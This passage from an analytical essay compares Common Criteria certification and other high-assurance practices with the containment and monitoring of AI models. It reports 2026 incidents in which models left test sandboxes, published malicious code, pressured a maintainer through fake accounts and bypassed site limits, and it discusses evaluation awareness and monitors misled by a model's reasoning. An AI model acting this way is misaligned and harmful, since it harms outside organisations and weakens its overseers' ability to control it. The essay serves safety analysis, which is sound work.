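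But the trap door was a handful of instructions that did the same thing every time, and it had no way to detect Honeywell's search for it. A model responds to the people examining it. After one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might have caused real harm. The model more readily admitted that they might have when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

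Developers may also have to assume that their model is bad at deception. Anthropic's risk assessment for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, assumed, among other things, that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. A laboratory testing a smart card does not need this assumption, because a card cannot work out what the evaluators hope to see. The assumption gets harder to defend as models improve, and much of the evidence for it has to come from the model's own behaviour.

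High-assurance computing has a partial answer. If the owner gives a partition no route to the network, the program inside cannot persuade the kernel to open one. It might still persuade a person who can change the settings, so containment depends on those people too.

### An attacker beyond the top of the scale

Under the Common Criteria methodology, an attack that scores 25 points or more needs an attacker "beyond High", the scale's highest category, although scores can reach 57. A product that one expert could break in seven months can therefore earn the same top grade as one that would take a team of experts with custom-built machines and inside knowledge to break.

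This does little harm for bank cards, because few thieves would go to more trouble than that. It matters more for a model that can work without a break, with many copies running at once. In the incidents Anthropic examined, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would score 0 or 1 for time. Those models mostly needed only basic techniques against poorly protected systems. OpenAI's models did something harder in July 2026, when they broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

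Adding more levels at the top, as RAND did for state hackers, would help only if someone could tell which level a future model belongs to. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI addresses this kind of uncertainty by requiring developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026). A margin is sensible, but nobody knows how wide it should be when no one has observed the attacker.

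The Common Criteria methodology contains a better reply, since it rules out any attack for which there is no window of opportunity. A data diode is designed to leave no such window, because it has no return path for even a brilliant attacker to use. Meltdown showed that claims of impossibility can fail too. They fail because an assumption was false, but engineers can list and check assumptions without knowing how clever the attacker is.

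### A small enclosure around a model nobody understands

Schell's argument that only the kernel has to be correct is attractive because no one can analyse a large AI model the way evaluators analyse a kernel. Anthropic had Mythos 5, its training data and tools for reading its internal states, but could not find a single root cause for the model's "biased reasoning", its habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A vendor seeking EAL6 has to supply a simple, layered design, which no developer could do for a model like this.

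A proof like seL4's covers every program that runs on the kernel, so in principle nobody needs to understand the model. In practice, the system confining the model is much bigger than the kernel. It includes the specialised processors that run the model, the software that drives them, the network settings and the people who maintain all of it. To be useful, the model must also be able to send out text and code that others will act on, and the kernel can't vet these, just as it couldn't vet the mail program's letters.

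The 2026 incidents support both sides. Claude found an open connection to the internet, so it did not have to defeat a kernel, and a proof about the kernel would not have closed that connection. But Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, so simple isolation would probably have held against these models. That is a reason to prove a few short statements, such as "no path leads from this machine to the internet", and to accept that no proof will cover the model's permitted output.

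### Approving a version that is about to be replaced

A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed version of a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. ENISA's figure of three person-months covers only the attack testing of a single chip at the top grade, not the design review. Windows 2000 received its certificate 32 months after it went on sale in February 2000, though some of that time may have passed before the evaluation began. A developer releasing a model every ten weeks would release more than a dozen in 32 months.

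Even much quicker outside tests do not always fit the release schedule. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

The pace would matter less if each model behaved much like the last. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the 2026 incidents as two simulations and ran eight of its models through them. In one, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but no permitted method would work. In the other, it could not finish an ordinary software task without probing the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in).

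| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

(Anthropic's caption calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in its figures.) An automated examiner was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict what happens in ordinary use. However, they show that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Someone who approved Opus 4.8 and assumed Mythos 5 would be similar would have been badly wrong about the first test.

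Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. It had trained one on exercises that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic could not tell that the difference between the versions mattered, and it released the one trained without the exercises, a decision it now considers a mistake.

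One way around the problem is to approve the enclosure, which can stay the same while the models inside it change. This works for a claim such as "no path leads to the internet". It works less well for a claim that the enclosure resists attackers of a certain strength, because each new model may be a stronger attacker, so the developer would have to repeat the attack tests with every release.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar argument, that tests before release are necessary but more weight should go to gradual release, live monitoring and permission that has to be renewed. Older regimes offer a precedent for continuing checks after approval. Feakins and colleagues note that the British military keeps reassessing equipment until it retires it, and American nuclear units are inspected at least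 every two years. AI developers would need much more frequent checks.

### A second checker with the same faults

According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), other AI models are now the main check on the models that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models. This arrangement resembles a two-person rule, in which the second person adds little if even a tenth of the pair's lapses have a shared cause. The problem is likely to be worse for two copies of one model, because they share nearly everything.

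In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic selected these runs because they went wrong, so they do not show how often copies of a model fail together. They do suggest that any of the four copies would have supervised the others poorly.

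A monitor built on a different model can also fail if it relies on the reasoning of the model it checks. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor based on the older Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Using a competitor's model as the monitor might not solve this either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found invalid excuses for harmful actions in models from several providers, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

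Another of Anthropic's experiments is more encouraging. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A copy can evidently catch another copy's mistake if it does not start from the same assumptions, so the information a checker sees may matter more than which model does the checking.

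Developers can also measure shared faults by giving two models the same thousand cases and counting how often both fail. The nuclear programme could hardly do this with pairs of airmen. The count would cover only failures that someone had thought to test for, and it would be less reliable if the models had helped to build the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each already used a model to debug the systems that evaluated it.

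### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a chip in a laboratory, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, even if nobody tells it. Advance knowledge can make a test worthless, as happened with the mock attacks at Y-12 once managers told the guards what to expect.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, tested before its release, considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind the finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

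A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic used a narrower measure for the same model, counting only audits in which the model's internal states suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

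A model that suspects a test could behave better or worse because of it. A model that hides its aims would behave well. Mythos 5 did something closer to the opposite in Anthropic's simulations, where it took severely harmful actions only after stating that at least some of what it saw was fake. It was right in the simulations, but it had reasoned the same way in the real incident and been wrong.

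Testers are already finding good results hard to interpret. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic also disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in simulations of the incident at AISI because training had improved them or because they had noticed the test.

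Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. A clean result in a penetration test is always weaker evidence than a discovered flaw, and it is weaker still when the test subject is a model that recognises tests.

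This problem affects tests of the enclosure less than tests of the model's character, because engineers do not have to fool the model. They can tell it that it is in a test and ask it to break out. But the model must try its hardest, and a misaligned one might hold back. The EU code asks developers to use methods that make this deliberate underperformance less likely, but engineers still need human attackers and checks of the design alongside the model.

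### The breaches of 2026

Some breach data on AI containment now exist. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August it checked more transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January.

All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

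According to Anthropic, the OpenAI models that broke out in July also went on to reach another company's live systems, those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

AISI had its own incident in July, with the important difference that it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported that no real harm resulted.

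In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described smaller cases in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a permit. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

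### An assumption that nobody tested

Anthropic and its partner assumed that the system had no connection to an untrusted network, which is the kind of assumption that Common Criteria evaluators accept without testing. They had switched off Claude's usual safeguards against hacking, which is safe only if the environment is sealed, and neither company knew that the environment was not sealed.

In one respect this was worse than the Windows 2000 case, where buyers could have checked whether Microsoft's assumption held in their own offices. Here the false assumption was also in the model's instructions, and Mythos 5 kept returning to the idea that everything it could reach must be part of a simulation, despite a good deal of evidence against it.

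Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped. A standard Common Criteria evaluation would have required neither, because both concern the environment. The nuclear plants' rule of two independent measures is a better model, because it means one wrong setting should never be enough to cause a failure. The mistake also came from a misunderstanding between two organisations. Some AI researchers have implied that a developer's culture and organisation matter to a safety case only for weaker models. Feakins and colleagues suggested the reverse, and these incidents support that view.

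AISI left the connection open by design, so the assumption that failed was that the model would stay within the exercise. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is consistent with the view of the 1972 Air Force panel.

### From small breaches to a catastrophic one

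Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September, after rerunning parts of them with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious.

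These cases cannot give a general failure rate. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while nine in 43 is about one in five, a difference of nearly 5,000 times. The two counts do not measure quite the same thing, and many of the 141,006 runs may have had no open connection, but the gap suggests that the rate depends strongly on the task and the set-up. A misaligned model would also have some control over when and where it acted.

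The records are also incomplete. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Claude did not try to hide what it had done in any of the four cases, so they were about as easy to find as such breaches are likely to be. Breaches by a model that hid its actions would be under-represented in such records or missing from them.

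Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The surgeons' rule of three would put the rate of worse incidents below one in 160 million, but that figure would be almost meaningless. Most of the transcripts probably came from situations where no catastrophe was possible, and none came from the more capable models that people worry about. Claude itself also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

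The small breaches are better evidence about particular claims. They show that these test environments were not sealed, and that a model will not always stop once it has good reason to think its target is real. One model did stop after concluding this, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. The breaches also give developers specific faults to fix and retest, as the Goldsboro accident did for Sandia's engineers.

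The incidents do not show how a stronger model would behave if it wanted to escape. The Claude models kept to their assigned tasks and showed no sign of wider aims, and people could contain the damage afterwards. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots". They show that something can go wrong, but developers who respond to them may prevent the next small breach without learning how likely a catastrophic one is.
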